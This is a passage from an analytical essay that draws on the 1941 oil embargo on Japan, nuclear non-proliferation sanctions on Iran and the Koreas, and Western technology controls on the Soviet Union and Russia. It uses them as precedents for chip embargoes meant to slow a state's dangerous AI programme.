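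But Japan had to act well before its oil ran out, because it needed fuel to fight until the captured oil fields were producing. The Board forecast that two years of war would leave only 0.15 million tons of the reserve. If Japan stayed at peace and its stock lasted 18 to 24 months, it would use 0.35 to 0.47 million tons a month, so a delay of ten to thirteen days would use up that margin. The Board warned that if war began in March instead of December, demand would exceed supply by the middle of the second year.

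This narrow margin was partly guesswork. The Board's figures omitted fuel at the navy's forward bases, and its estimate of shipping losses proved far too low. Ministers still based their plans on these figures.

### How the figure became a deadline

The Board's president, Teiichi Suzuki, had already argued in late July that the blockade would cause Japan to collapse within two years, according to Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told the Emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. At that stage, Nagano therefore advised leaving the Tripartite Pact and reaching an agreement with the United States.

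On 6 September Japan's leaders agreed at a conference before the Emperor to continue negotiating while preparing for war. *Shift of Emphasis* gives early October as the date for completing the preparations, while a translation titled *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941* gives late October. On 24 September the army and navy chiefs asked the government to choose between war and peace by 15 October. The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, wanted more time for diplomacy, but his war minister, Hideki Tojo, refused to secure an agreement by withdrawing troops from China. Konoe resigned in mid-October and Tojo succeeded him.

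A second conference, on 5 November, gave the negotiators until midnight on 30 November. Tojo warned that in two years Japan would have no petroleum for military use. The carriers sailed for Hawaii on 26 November. The government finally decided on war on 1 December, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

Japan's military chiefs had other reasons for haste besides oil. They worried about the weather, and wanted the southern campaign largely finished by mid-March in case the Soviet Union attacked in the north. The navy also expected its tonnage to fall from 70 per cent of the American total in late 1941 to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 in 1943 and 30 in 1944. That decline came from American shipbuilding and would have continued even if the oil had kept flowing.

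### What Washington meant to signal

Roosevelt wanted the freeze to be adjustable. He described it as a noose around Japan's neck that he would "jerk now and then". He intended to keep some oil flowing because he thought a complete cut-off would drive Japan to seize the Dutch East Indies. Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, opposed the freeze. In a statement reproduced by Mises Daily, he recalled warning the State Department that if Japan had no oil, it would go somewhere and take it.

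The licensing procedure allowed officials to turn this flexible freeze into a full embargo. A Japanese buyer needed an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to spend frozen dollars, so officials could stop a shipment without announcing an oil embargo. According to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*, a committee of three held this power while Roosevelt met Churchill off Newfoundland and Secretary of State Cordell Hull was on holiday. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, dominated the committee. According to Friar Musings' blog post *Unintended Consequences* (2026), Acheson thought partial accommodation would damage American credibility. He also believed that no rational Japanese could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States. The officials refused every Japanese application.

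Roosevelt discovered the oil cut-off when he returned in August and did not reverse it. Record finds his reasons unclear but suggests that he may have feared appearing to retreat. If so, his officials had tied his hands, in Fearon's sense, even though he had not chosen to make a commitment. Lehmann (2009) instead concludes that the embargo was purposeful and grew out of a policy dating from the years after the First World War. The disagreement matters for judging Roosevelt, but Japan's leaders had to deal with the cut-off whether or not he had intended it.

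The embargo showed that Washington would accept a serious risk of war, but Roosevelt never openly threatened war. In August 1941 Churchill proposed that the British and American governments warn Japan that further expansion might lead to war, but Roosevelt would not go that far. Japan's leaders assumed that the United States would fight for the British and Dutch colonies anyway. They doubted that Americans would endure a long war, and stopping oil sales did little to persuade them otherwise.

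In return for restoring trade, Washington asked Japan to leave the Tripartite Pact and withdraw from both Indochina and China, which would have meant giving up most of what Japan had conquered since 1937. It was unclear whether "China" included Manchuria. When the president of the Privy Council asked about this on 1 December, Japan's foreign minister replied that he wasn't sure but believed it did.

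In November Japan and the United States discussed a narrower bargain. Japan offered to advance no further than Indochina and to withdraw its troops from the south of it, in return for oil, normal trade and an end to American interference in its dealings with China. American officials drafted a temporary agreement, which Stark supported because it would allow time to strengthen the Philippines. Chiang Kai-shek, China's leader, protested bitterly against the draft, and Churchill backed him. On 26 November Hull sent Japan the full American terms instead.

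### Whether the embargo caused the war

Dale Copeland, Edward Miller and Scott Sagan each support a different part of the case that it did. Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War*, as an H-Diplo/ISSF review summarises it, argues that major foreign policy decisions depend on the trade leaders expect in future. For this to explain 1941, Japan's leaders must have expected to get no oil on terms they could accept. The reviewer has doubts about Copeland's theory and research design, but the Japanese record fits his argument well on this point. A paper written for the September conference predicted that any concession would lead the United States to demand more.

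The embargo's effect also depended on Japan having no other way to get oil. Miller's *Bankrupting the Enemy* emphasises Japan's access to money. Japan had hidden dollars in New York, which Vandenbroeck puts at $160 million, enough to buy American oil for three years. After bank examiners found the money in 1940, Japan hurried to withdraw it, and Washington came to see freezing Japan's dollars as more damaging than banning particular goods. The Treasury also refused to buy Japan's gold, and the United States had the only open gold market. Japan could not make its own fuel either. Its Planning Board reported that the synthetic petrol industry could not produce any appreciable quantity.

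Japan's oil stock was falling with no replacement in sight, so its chances in a war got worse each month. This created a severe commitment problem. Even so, its leaders would have waited if they had not preferred a war they might well lose to the American terms. Sagan, whom Record quotes, argues that this preference was rational given what they valued. He found "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives" rather than a rush to national suicide. Nagano, who had favoured an agreement in the summer, said in September that Japan would rather go down fighting than surrender without a struggle.

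The embargo does much to explain why Japan moved on the Indies in December 1941, but it does not fully explain the attack on Pearl Harbor. The oil Japan wanted was in Dutch territory, and Roosevelt doubted that Congress would go to war for European colonies. The House of Representatives had extended conscription that August by a single vote. Japan's navy insisted, perhaps wrongly, that Britain and the United States were inseparable, so it planned to strike the American fleet first.

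Japan's earlier conduct is evidence against the whole argument. Okazaki and Okubo trace its search for a self-sufficient empire to army officers who studied Germany's defeat in the First World War. Admiral Yamamoto had his staff working on a strike against Pearl Harbor in January 1941. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, an imperial conference decided to expand southward even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. On this view, the embargo was a response to a decision Japan had already made.

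The July decision authorised the occupation of southern Indochina and preparations for war, but it did not settle everything. According to *Shift of Emphasis*, Japan meant the occupation partly as a threat to make the Dutch sell it oil, and the American reaction came as a complete surprise. In March the navy had only an extremely rough study of a total war with Britain and the United States, and the army and navy did not agree on a joint plan of attack until mid-August, after the freeze.

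Okazaki and Okubo's account of self-reinforcing cycles of aggression and sanctions seems to fit the evidence best. The embargo probably determined when Japan went to war and made a peaceful delay much less attractive, but it did not create Japan's ambitions. Continued oil sales would have fuelled the conquest of China and perhaps led to a later war. The better alternative, if there was one, was to keep selling Japan some oil and offer a settlement it could accept without giving up everything at once.

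### Would a chip embargo set a similar deadline?

Installed chips work for years, so a state cut off from new ones could run the same models next year as it does today, apart from gradual failures. Japan, by contrast, expected to run out of oil because its ships burned it. The target of a chip embargo could not predict a month in which its data centres would stop. This weakens the pressure to strike early, since Japan's estimate of when its oil would run out did much to determine when it attacked.

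The target would still fall behind. Suppose it and its rival start with equal computing power, the target adds none, and the rival doubles its stock every year. The target's share of their combined total falls from a half to a third after one year, a fifth after two and a ninth after three. Japan faced a similar decline in warships and treated it as a reason to fight soon. A state that worries about its relative position would therefore get little reassurance from having durable chips. If its leaders also believed that the first state to build ASI would dominate all others, the date by which they expected their rival to build it would be a deadline much like Japan's in 1941.

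Making its own chips would help the target more. If it added half its original stock each year in the same example, it would have about 24 per cent of the total after three years instead of 11. It would still be losing ground, but leaders who expected domestic output to keep growing could hope to catch up, which would give them a reason to wait. This effect would be weaker if the factories depended on imported machines and spare parts that the sender had also cut off. The machines would then wear out, and the leaders might again be able to estimate how long they had.

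War would also be a poorer way to replace missing chips than missing oil. Japan could expect output from captured oil fields to rise within a few years. A captured chip factory would still need foreign equipment, materials and expertise, so an invader might get very little from it. That reduces the incentive to seize factories but not to destroy those supplying a rival, so Taiwan needs separate treatment.

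A target with many installed chips could also act early without attacking anybody. It could use them all for one large training run while they were still competitive, and spend less time testing. Even if a chip embargo seemed less likely than the oil embargo to provoke a war, it could therefore hasten the dangerous AI project it was meant to prevent.

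## Sanctions on states that threatened to build nuclear weapons

Several governments have used the prospect of a nuclear weapon to get something from the United States. In the 1960s Japanese leaders quietly linked Japan's nuclear future to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had held since 1945. In 1993 North Korean diplomats offered to give up their country's weapons programme in exchange for political and material concessions. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe, 2015) adds Italy, West Germany, Pakistan, Libya and Iran. These are the closest precedents for a threat to build dangerous AI, because each state bargained with a weapon it did not yet have.

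### Why being close to a bomb can weaken the threat

Volpe argues that nuclear latency, the capacity to build a bomb, gives a state bargaining power only if the state can convince others that it will build one if they refuse concessions and won't if they grant them. Progress towards a bomb makes the threat more believable but the promise less believable.

The hardest step towards a bomb is making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. A state can enrich uranium, usually by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges to raise the share of the fissile isotope, or it can reprocess spent reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Until a state can do one of these, its threat is weak, and others can stop it fairly easily by pressing its suppliers or bombing a reactor, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Once it can enrich or reprocess, it still has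 to produce enough material for a weapon and assemble one.

Each of these steps also makes a state's promise of restraint less credible. The state has more to dismantle, others would have less warning if it cheated, and a mature programme is hard to reverse. Volpe concludes that a state's bargaining position is best when it first operates enrichment or reprocessing technology.

Suppose a new nuclear power would do 10 units of harm to US interests. Washington should then give up at most 10 units multiplied by the amount the deal reduces the chance of a bomb.

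| State of the programme | Chance of a bomb if Washington refuses | Chance of a bomb if it pays | Most it should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No working enrichment | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Enrichment just begun | 50% | 10% | 4 |
| Months from a bomb | 90% | 70% | 2 |

A state months from a bomb is the most frightening, but it can win only half as much in concessions as one that has just begun to enrich uranium. It could win more by accepting inspectors, limits on its equipment or an outside mediator, although it gives up more by doing so the further its program has advanced.

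North Korea fits Volpe's theory fairly well. It struck a deal in 1994, soon after completing a large reprocessing plant, and by 2007, after its first nuclear test, it was reluctant to disable its programme. Iran is a harder case because it already had thousands of working centrifuges when it signed a nuclear agreement in July 2015, four days after Volpe's university approved his thesis. Volpe had allowed that an advanced state could still reassure others if it made large concessions up front for modest rewards, which is roughly what Iran did, but such a broad exception makes the theory hard to refute. He kept the central claim in *Leveraging Latency* (2023), which New Books Network summarises as a trade-off between threatening to build and promising restraint.

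Volpe's list can't show how often such threats succeed, because it includes only states that tried to bargain. It leaves out Iraq, for example. Iraqi scientists could make small amounts of fissile material by 1987, but the country's leader wanted a weapon and never offered to trade the programme away.

A state that responds to a threat to build nuclear weapons with sanctions must also assure the threatening state that it will lift them if that state complies. A deal therefore needs a believable promise from each side, and either side can cause it to fail.

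### Iran's centrifuges under sanctions

Iran began seeking nuclear technology in the 1980s. According to figures Volpe cites, it took 17 years to start running its first centrifuge plant, while Japan took eight. Japan had foreign help, but Iran had to buy much of its equipment on the black market because suppliers had tightened their export controls. Those controls probably delayed Iran by years, though Volpe also blames poor management.

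In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment complex at Natanz. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) first visited it in February 2003, according to Iran Watch, a project that tracks Iran's weapons programmes. Iran suspended enrichment while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, then resumed it in 2006. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council that year, and the Council imposed its first sanctions on the country in December.

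| Date of count | Centrifuges at Natanz | Pressure on Iran |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 328, in a pilot plant | First UN sanctions, December 2006 |
| End of March 2007 | 984, in the main plant | Second UN round, March 2007 |
| April 2007 | 1,312 | |
| June 2009 | 7,052, of which 4,920 were enriching | Third UN round, March 2008 |
| November 2009 | Almost 9,000 | Stuxnet, late 2009 or early 2010 |
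| January 2010 | 6,724 usable, of which 3,772 were enriching | |
| October 2011 | About 8,000, of which 6,000 were enriching | Fourth UN round, June 2010 |
| February 2012 | 8,808 operating | EU oil embargo agreed, January 2012 |
| August 2013 | About 18,000 in all Iranian plants, over 10,000 running | Oil embargo in force from July 2012 |

Most of these counts came from IAEA inspectors. The Jewish Press (2013) reports the 2006 count, and Arms Control Wonk's blog post *1,300 Centrifuges at the FEP* (2007) gives the two for 2007. The counts from 2009 to 2011 come from analyses by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, including *IAEA Report on Iran* (Albright and Shire, 2009) and the Institute's later supplement (2011). The February 2012 count is from acamedia.info's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*. The last count is a claim by Iran's outgoing nuclear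 chief, reported in ISNA's *18,000 centrifuges working in Iran* (2013).

Iran went from 328 centrifuges to almost 9,000 while the Security Council imposed three rounds of sanctions. The only clear fall in the table coincides with Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged the machines. In the summer of 2011 the total was stuck at about 8,000, and *Iran’s Rapid Expansion of its Enrichment Facilities Continues* (Jones, 2013) notes that some commentators said sanctions had cut off Iran's materials and capped the programme. The total more than doubled over the next two years.

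Sanctions and export controls may still have made Iran's centrifuges worse. Iran Watch reports that the IR-1, Iran's basic model, has achieved less than a third of the output of the European design it is allegedly based on. Difficulty buying good parts and weak Iranian engineering are both plausible reasons.

In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed another enrichment plant, which Iran had built inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make weapons material.

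### The agreement of 2015 and what followed

The heaviest economic sanctions came in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States penalised foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. In July 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and accept closer inspection. In return, the UN, the European Union and the United States lifted most of their nuclear sanctions.

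Sanctions probably helped bring about Iran's agreement to cap its uranium enrichment, since Iran had been asking for sanctions relief. Jacob (2023), who compared Iran with Iraq, Taiwan and Libya, found that sanctions sometimes played a significant intermediary part in ending weapons programmes, by limiting a state's resources or changing its motives. But the United States had originally demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether, and it accepted a cap because Iran's stock of centrifuges was growing.

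In 2018 the United States left the agreement and reimposed its sanctions, despite evidence that Iran was complying. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. By October 2022 it had 4,000 advanced centrifuges at three sites (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, *Iran’s Vastly Increased Advanced Centrifuge Deployment at Natanz Underground Facility*, 2022). Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* puts the output of some advanced models at four to five times that of the older IR-1. If all 4,000 performed that well, they could do the work of 16,000 to 20,000 IR-1s, about as many as Iran had in 2013.

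Iran started enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021, days after saboteurs attacked Natanz. Weapons usually need about 90 per cent, but reaching 60 per cent takes most of the enrichment work required. The renewed sanctions gave Iran a reason to abandon the limits, but the timing suggests that the sabotage prompted this step.

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which by the IAEA's measure was enough for ten weapons if enriched further. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel started bombing that morning, and the United States later joined. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether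 it contains nuclear material.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law after the strikes, though inspectors returned to some undamaged sites that year, as Radio Farda's *آژانس* reported in November 2025. By then, Britain, France and Germany had restored the UN sanctions through the snapback procedure. A larger war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader. A preliminary deal followed in June, and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, warned that Iran's pledge not to build a weapon would need "very strong" verification, according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026). This is the most severe form of Volpe's problem with promises, because Iran has the material and nobody outside the country knows where all of it is.

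The fighting resumed. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but no other site (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In October Grossi told the Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants, which is mildly reassuring about those plants but not about places the agency doesn't know of. On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the bombed plants until the war was definitively over (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026).

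### South Korea, Taiwan and North Korea

In the mid-1970s South Korea signed contracts with France for a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Its government was alarmed by American plans to make Asian allies more responsible for their own defence, and Volpe interprets the nuclear project as an attempt to reverse that policy. Washington warned that going ahead with the project would put the entire security relationship in doubt. South Korea, which depended on American troops to deter the North, cancelled the French contract. In Volpe's terms, it had made its threat too early, before it had any technology that would have been a sacrifice to give up.

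Taiwan had gone somewhat further, with a research reactor from Canada and a small reprocessing laboratory. The United States, which supplied Taiwan's arms and the fuel for its power stations, pressed it in 1976 and 1977 to dismantle the laboratory. Taiwan complied, but secretly resumed the work in the 1980s. The United States found out partly through a senior Taiwanese scientist who was working for the CIA, and in 1988 it made Taiwan close the reactor. American pressure worked both times, although Taiwan's first concession did not keep it from trying again.

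Trade was a minor part of what either ally stood to lose. Threatening to withdraw military protection is a much heavier punishment than an ordinary sanction, and it also includes an assurance that an ally that gives up its bomb will keep the protection. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, writes that Washington generally managed allies who doubted its reliability with this combination of coercion and reassurance.

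North Korea had no American protection to lose. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, it froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil, two power reactors and an easing of sanctions. The freeze lasted eight years. Volpe thinks the North's promise was credible for a while because the regime then depended on the energy imports to survive.

In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a CNAS commentary, the political scientist Nicholas Miller blames both the United States and North Korea for the collapse of the 1994 Agreed Framework. The United States repeatedly delayed the benefits it had promised, and North Korea secretly began to enrich uranium. The United States abandoned the framework after discovering the enrichment in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Later sanctions were much heavier but did not reverse the programme.

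The inspectors who monitored North Korea's frozen plutonium plants had done their job, but the country had started on another route to a nuclear weapon. A deal that monitored only the largest AI data centres would leave a similar gap if a state could reach the same capability with smaller ones.

### Which states sanctions deter

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) offers a general explanation for these contrasts. Miller finds that since the late 1970s sanctions have not stopped weapons programmes already under way, but the threat of them has deterred states from starting, mainly states that depend on the United States for trade or security. He draws on a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a dataset of American non-proliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

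In the late 1970s, Congress made the threat of sanctions credible. After India's nuclear test in 1974, it passed laws that cut off American aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing technology without adequate safeguards. A government considering a bomb could now expect a penalty, rather than hope as earlier governments had that Washington would ignore its program.

This produces a selection effect like the one that hides successful threats, but harder to detect. Suppose ten states want a bomb, and six of them depend on the United States. The laws deter five of the six, so only five states start programmes. The United States sanctions all five, and only the dependent one gives in. Sanctions then seem to work one time in five, although the policy has stopped six of the ten states from getting a bomb. Even the TIES data on threats would leave out the five deterred states, since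 nobody needs to threaten a state that never starts a programme.

Miller's doctoral thesis (2014) makes an exception for a dependent state that has underestimated the chance of sanctions. A credible threat can then stop a programme already under way, as in his examples of Taiwan and Pakistan. The halt in Pakistan did not last. Volpe describes Pakistan's government trading limits on the programme for American military aid under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and the country tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

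The timing leaves some doubt about Miller's explanation, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries coordinate their controls, also arose after India's test. Fewer states may have started programmes because the equipment became harder to buy, rather than because of the threat of sanctions. The effects of sanctions and supplier controls are difficult to separate with a sample that ends in 2000, and they may have reinforced each other. Miller's finding that the decline was linked to dependence on the United States is some evidence for his view, since supplier controls should also have hindered states that did not rely on it.

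Assurance has become a larger problem since then. Miller pointed out in a 2019 commentary that sanctions on Iraq continued after it had dismantled its weapons programmes, and that the United States then invaded. Libya traded away its centrifuges in 2003, and in 2011 the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow Libya's leader. A reviewer for ISSF, an academic forum on security studies, writes that the American exit from the Iran agreement showed how tempting it is for presidents to abandon commitments made by the other party. Miller recommends involving Congress in deals earlier, giving sanctions relief promptly and not making it depend on unrelated disputes.

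If his findings carry over to AI, a threat of chip sanctions would work best on an American ally that had not yet begun a superintelligence project. It would work worst on China, which does not rely on the United States for its security and already has advanced AI programmes.

### Whether sanctions drive programmes underground

Critics argue that sanctions can bring about what they are meant to prevent. In *Our Own Worst Enemy*, Disney warned in 2012 that sanctions, sabotage and assassinations could lead officials in Tehran to agree on a more provocative course, possibly including a bomb. Kilcrease warns that excessive pressure can harden a target's resolve. On this view, sanctions give a state less reason to cooperate with inspectors and more reason to hide what it builds. The opposing view is that a state determined to build a weapon will hide it anyway, because exposure invites sanctions,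 sabotage and attack.

Iran's record allows a rough test of the timing.

| What Iran kept from inspectors | When | Sanctions at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plant | Until August 2002 | No UN sanctions |
| Suspected weapons work at undeclared sites | Until 2003 | No UN sanctions |
| Fordow enrichment plant | Until September 2009 | UN sanctions from December 2006 |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Declared in June 2025, never inspected | American sanctions since 2018 |
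| Location of its 60 per cent uranium | Since June 2025 | American sanctions, and UN sanctions again from September 2025 |

The secrecy began before the UN sanctions. Natanz was already under construction in 2002. The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear 'non-compliance'* cites Western officials who say the uranium traces behind the board's 2025 finding may be evidence of a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003. This favours the rival view but does not settle the question. The United States had embargoed Iran since 1995, and export controls had already driven Iranian buyers to the black market, so these restrictions directly caused some of the secrecy. Iran could also have hidden its plants to avoid sanctions it expected.

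Iran told the IAEA that it decided in 2007 to build the Fordow plant because of threats of military attack. But satellite images suggest that construction was under way in 2006, and perhaps earlier, so the project may have begun before the first UN round of sanctions. Nobody has established when Iran started on the Isfahan plant.

Sanctions and diplomatic pressure had a clearer effect on inspectors' access, which Iran reduced in response. Iran stopped applying the IAEA's stronger inspection rules in February 2006, after the agency's board reported it to the UN Security Council. In March 2007, days after the second round of UN sanctions, it stopped following a rule that required early notice of new nuclear facilities. In February 2021 it again stopped applying the stronger inspection rules, under a law meant to force the United States to lift its sanctions. Each step made it easier for Iran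 to build a hidden plant, whatever its original intentions.

Even so, inspectors kept visiting Iran's declared enrichment plants through nearly two decades of sanctions, and lost access when the plants were bombed. In November 2026, Iran's nuclear chief said his country had built underground sites because of the threat of American and Israeli attack (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the timing supports his claim. Burying a plant also helps protect it from bombs but not from sanctions.

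Other countries' programmes suggest that secrecy is common even without sanctions. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that more than 15 countries sought nuclear weapons after the first power reactor opened in 1954, but only five began doing so after starting a nuclear energy programme: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Most of the others took a more covert route or had begun seeking weapons before they had an energy programme. An open energy programme draws the attention of intelligence agencies and gives the state more to lose from sanctions, so a government that has already decided to build a bomb has good reason not to start such a programme.

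Sanctions can also raise the share of nuclear programmes that are secret without making any state more secretive. If they deter states that depend on the sanctioning country, the remaining programmes belong mostly to isolated governments that were always likely to hide them. A researcher comparing programmes before and after the 1970s might then wrongly conclude that sanctions led governments to hide their programmes.

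The rival view explains more of the evidence, but sanctions still do some harm. They probably did not cause Iran to hide its programme, but they gave it a reason to reduce inspectors' access, which made later hiding easier. Military attack seems to have damaged inspection much more, so a sender that combines sanctions with threats of force should expect the force to have the larger effect on inspection.

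### What nuclear inspectors have that AI lacks

The dispute over Iran's uranium is possible only because Iran once declared the material. The IAEA knows that 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium are unaccounted for because it measured the stock before the strikes. If a state closed its data centres to foreigners, outsiders could not say how many chips were missing, because nobody would have a comparable inventory.

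Nuclear work also leaves physical evidence. Inspectors detected uranium particles years after the suspected Iranian weapons work had ended, and began investigating them in 2018. Training an AI model leaves no such residue. A state can destroy a stock of uranium or ship it abroad under supervision, but it could delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy. A promise to stop is therefore harder to believe for an AI programme than for a nuclear one, and it becomes hard to believe at an earlier stage.

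A civilian programme also reveals less in AI than in the nuclear field. Civilian nuclear programmes bring in foreign suppliers and inspectors, which exposes military activity and makes sanctions more painful, according to a Belfer Center brief on Miller's work. A commercial AI industry depends on foreign suppliers too, at least for advanced chips, but buying chips does not bring in inspectors. Its data centres could therefore hide a dangerous project.

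Finally, the IAEA's board can find a state in breach of its treaty duties, as it did with Iran for failing to explain the traces. A state sanctioning an AI project would have no such finding to cite and would have to persuade other countries with its own intelligence. But a finding does not guarantee punishment. Russia and China voted against referring Iran in September 2026 and can veto any new measure in the Security Council, and Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", as Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reports.

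## Technology embargoes on Moscow: CoCom and the chip controls of 2022

From 1949 to 1994, Western governments tried to deny the Soviet bloc technology by restricting sales through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The controls of 2022 began as a deterrent threat. For about two months, a similar coalition warned that it would cut Russia off from chips and other goods used in weapons if it invaded Ukraine. When Russia invaded in February, the coalition imposed the controls, and their purpose became denial.

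### How CoCom worked, and what got through

CoCom's members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They never signed a treaty, and Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, describe a gentlemen's agreement, which suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Delegates met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of banned technologies, which included computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. Their decisions applied to all members at the same time. A government could ask for an exception to sell a listed item if it could show that the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to have a military use.

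During the détente of the 1970s, these exceptions numbered in the thousands each year. The Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. When Washington asked for more exceptions, its allies did too.

The Soviet Union also stole and smuggled a great deal of technology. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents worked to acquire foreign technology, around sixty of them near Silicon Valley. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

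Some Western firms sold banned goods willingly. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied computer-controlled milling machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment.

### Why Soviet computing still fell behind

Nobody has a reliable figure for how long CoCom delayed the Soviet Union. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the US Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. These estimates are hard to reconcile, and both came from officials with a stake in the controls. The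 economist Philip Hanson concluded only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy did more than CoCom to hold the country back. Factory managers had quotas to meet, and installing unfamiliar technology put those quotas at risk. Managers at one chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns. Soviet engineers tried to copy Western chips, but by the time they had reproduced a production line, the West had moved on to newer technology.

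The embargo and the planned economy probably reinforced each other's effects, though. A country that smuggles a machine gets no training, spare parts or updates with it, and Soviet factories were unusually bad at managing without them. A more capable economy would lose less from the same embargo, and Lind and Mastanduno argue that China's firms are much better at absorbing foreign technology.

### Longer lists, weaker enforcement and angry allies

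Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom: the lists of banned goods grow, enforcement weakens, and the controls set allies against one another.

CoCom's members meant to ban only technology with military uses, but almost any advanced industry can help an army. A 1976 report for the Pentagon shifted attention from finished products to the know-how for making them, and argued that even commercial computers prepared Soviet society to use advanced technology. In 1979 Soviet units invaded Afghanistan with trucks from a factory that used Western equipment. Washington then pressed its allies to restrict personal computers, including common commercial models.

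American presidents also tightened controls to punish the Soviet Union for putting a dissident on trial and for the crisis in Poland, while State Department officials sometimes wanted to relax them in return for arms control. The controls thus served as punishment as well as denial, and allies who had agreed to deny the Soviet Union military technology objected to CoCom becoming a general instrument of American foreign policy.

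A longer list of embargoed goods was harder to enforce. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members agreed on a narrow embargo. The worst dispute came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. The United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and applied them to European firms, which were then working on a pipeline project with Moscow. European governments told their companies to ignore the American embargo and fulfil their contracts.

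All this happened when the Warsaw Pact accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so Lind and Mastanduno expect coordination to be harder. They advise against founding a new CoCom because it would force allies to choose sides openly.

These lessons come from a regime that lasted 45 years, and Lind and Mastanduno accept that controls on choke points work best in the short term, before the target adapts. If a coalition needed to delay a dangerous AI project by only three years, it would matter less whether the embargo leaked badly by its tenth year.

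### The threat to Russia, December 2021 to February 2022

As Russian troops massed near Ukraine, President Biden warned on 10 December 2021 that an attack would have "devastating" consequences for Russia's economy, according to *Walking the Talk*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI. By 21 December, an unnamed official had told Reuters that the United States could also stop Russia from importing smartphones and important aircraft and car parts, as The Moscow Times reported in *U.S. Could Cut Off Russia's Smartphone, Car Imports Over Ukraine Invasion* (2021).

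In January officials threatened to use the foreign direct product rule to extend the ban to foreign-made goods. Washington had used the rule only once before, against the Chinese company Huawei, and it contributed to a 30 per cent fall in Huawei's annual revenue, according to Stars and Stripes (2022).

Two officials explained the plan to reporters on 25 January in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2022). They promised to "start at the top of the escalation ladder and stay there". They said export controls would harm sectors that Putin had championed, such as AI, quantum computing and aerospace, and would weaken his position "over the medium term". When a reporter asked whether Russia could turn to China instead, an official replied that this would make the Russian economy more brittle.

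Three days later officials narrowed the threat, saying the controls would target industry rather than consumers and would probably have a less immediate effect than the other measures, according to The Business Standard's *Russian industry targeted, not consumers, if Biden export curbs imposed*. On 2 February it was still unclear whether a chip ban would cover the whole country or only certain industries, Axios reported in *U.S. threatens Russia with a chip blockade* (2022).

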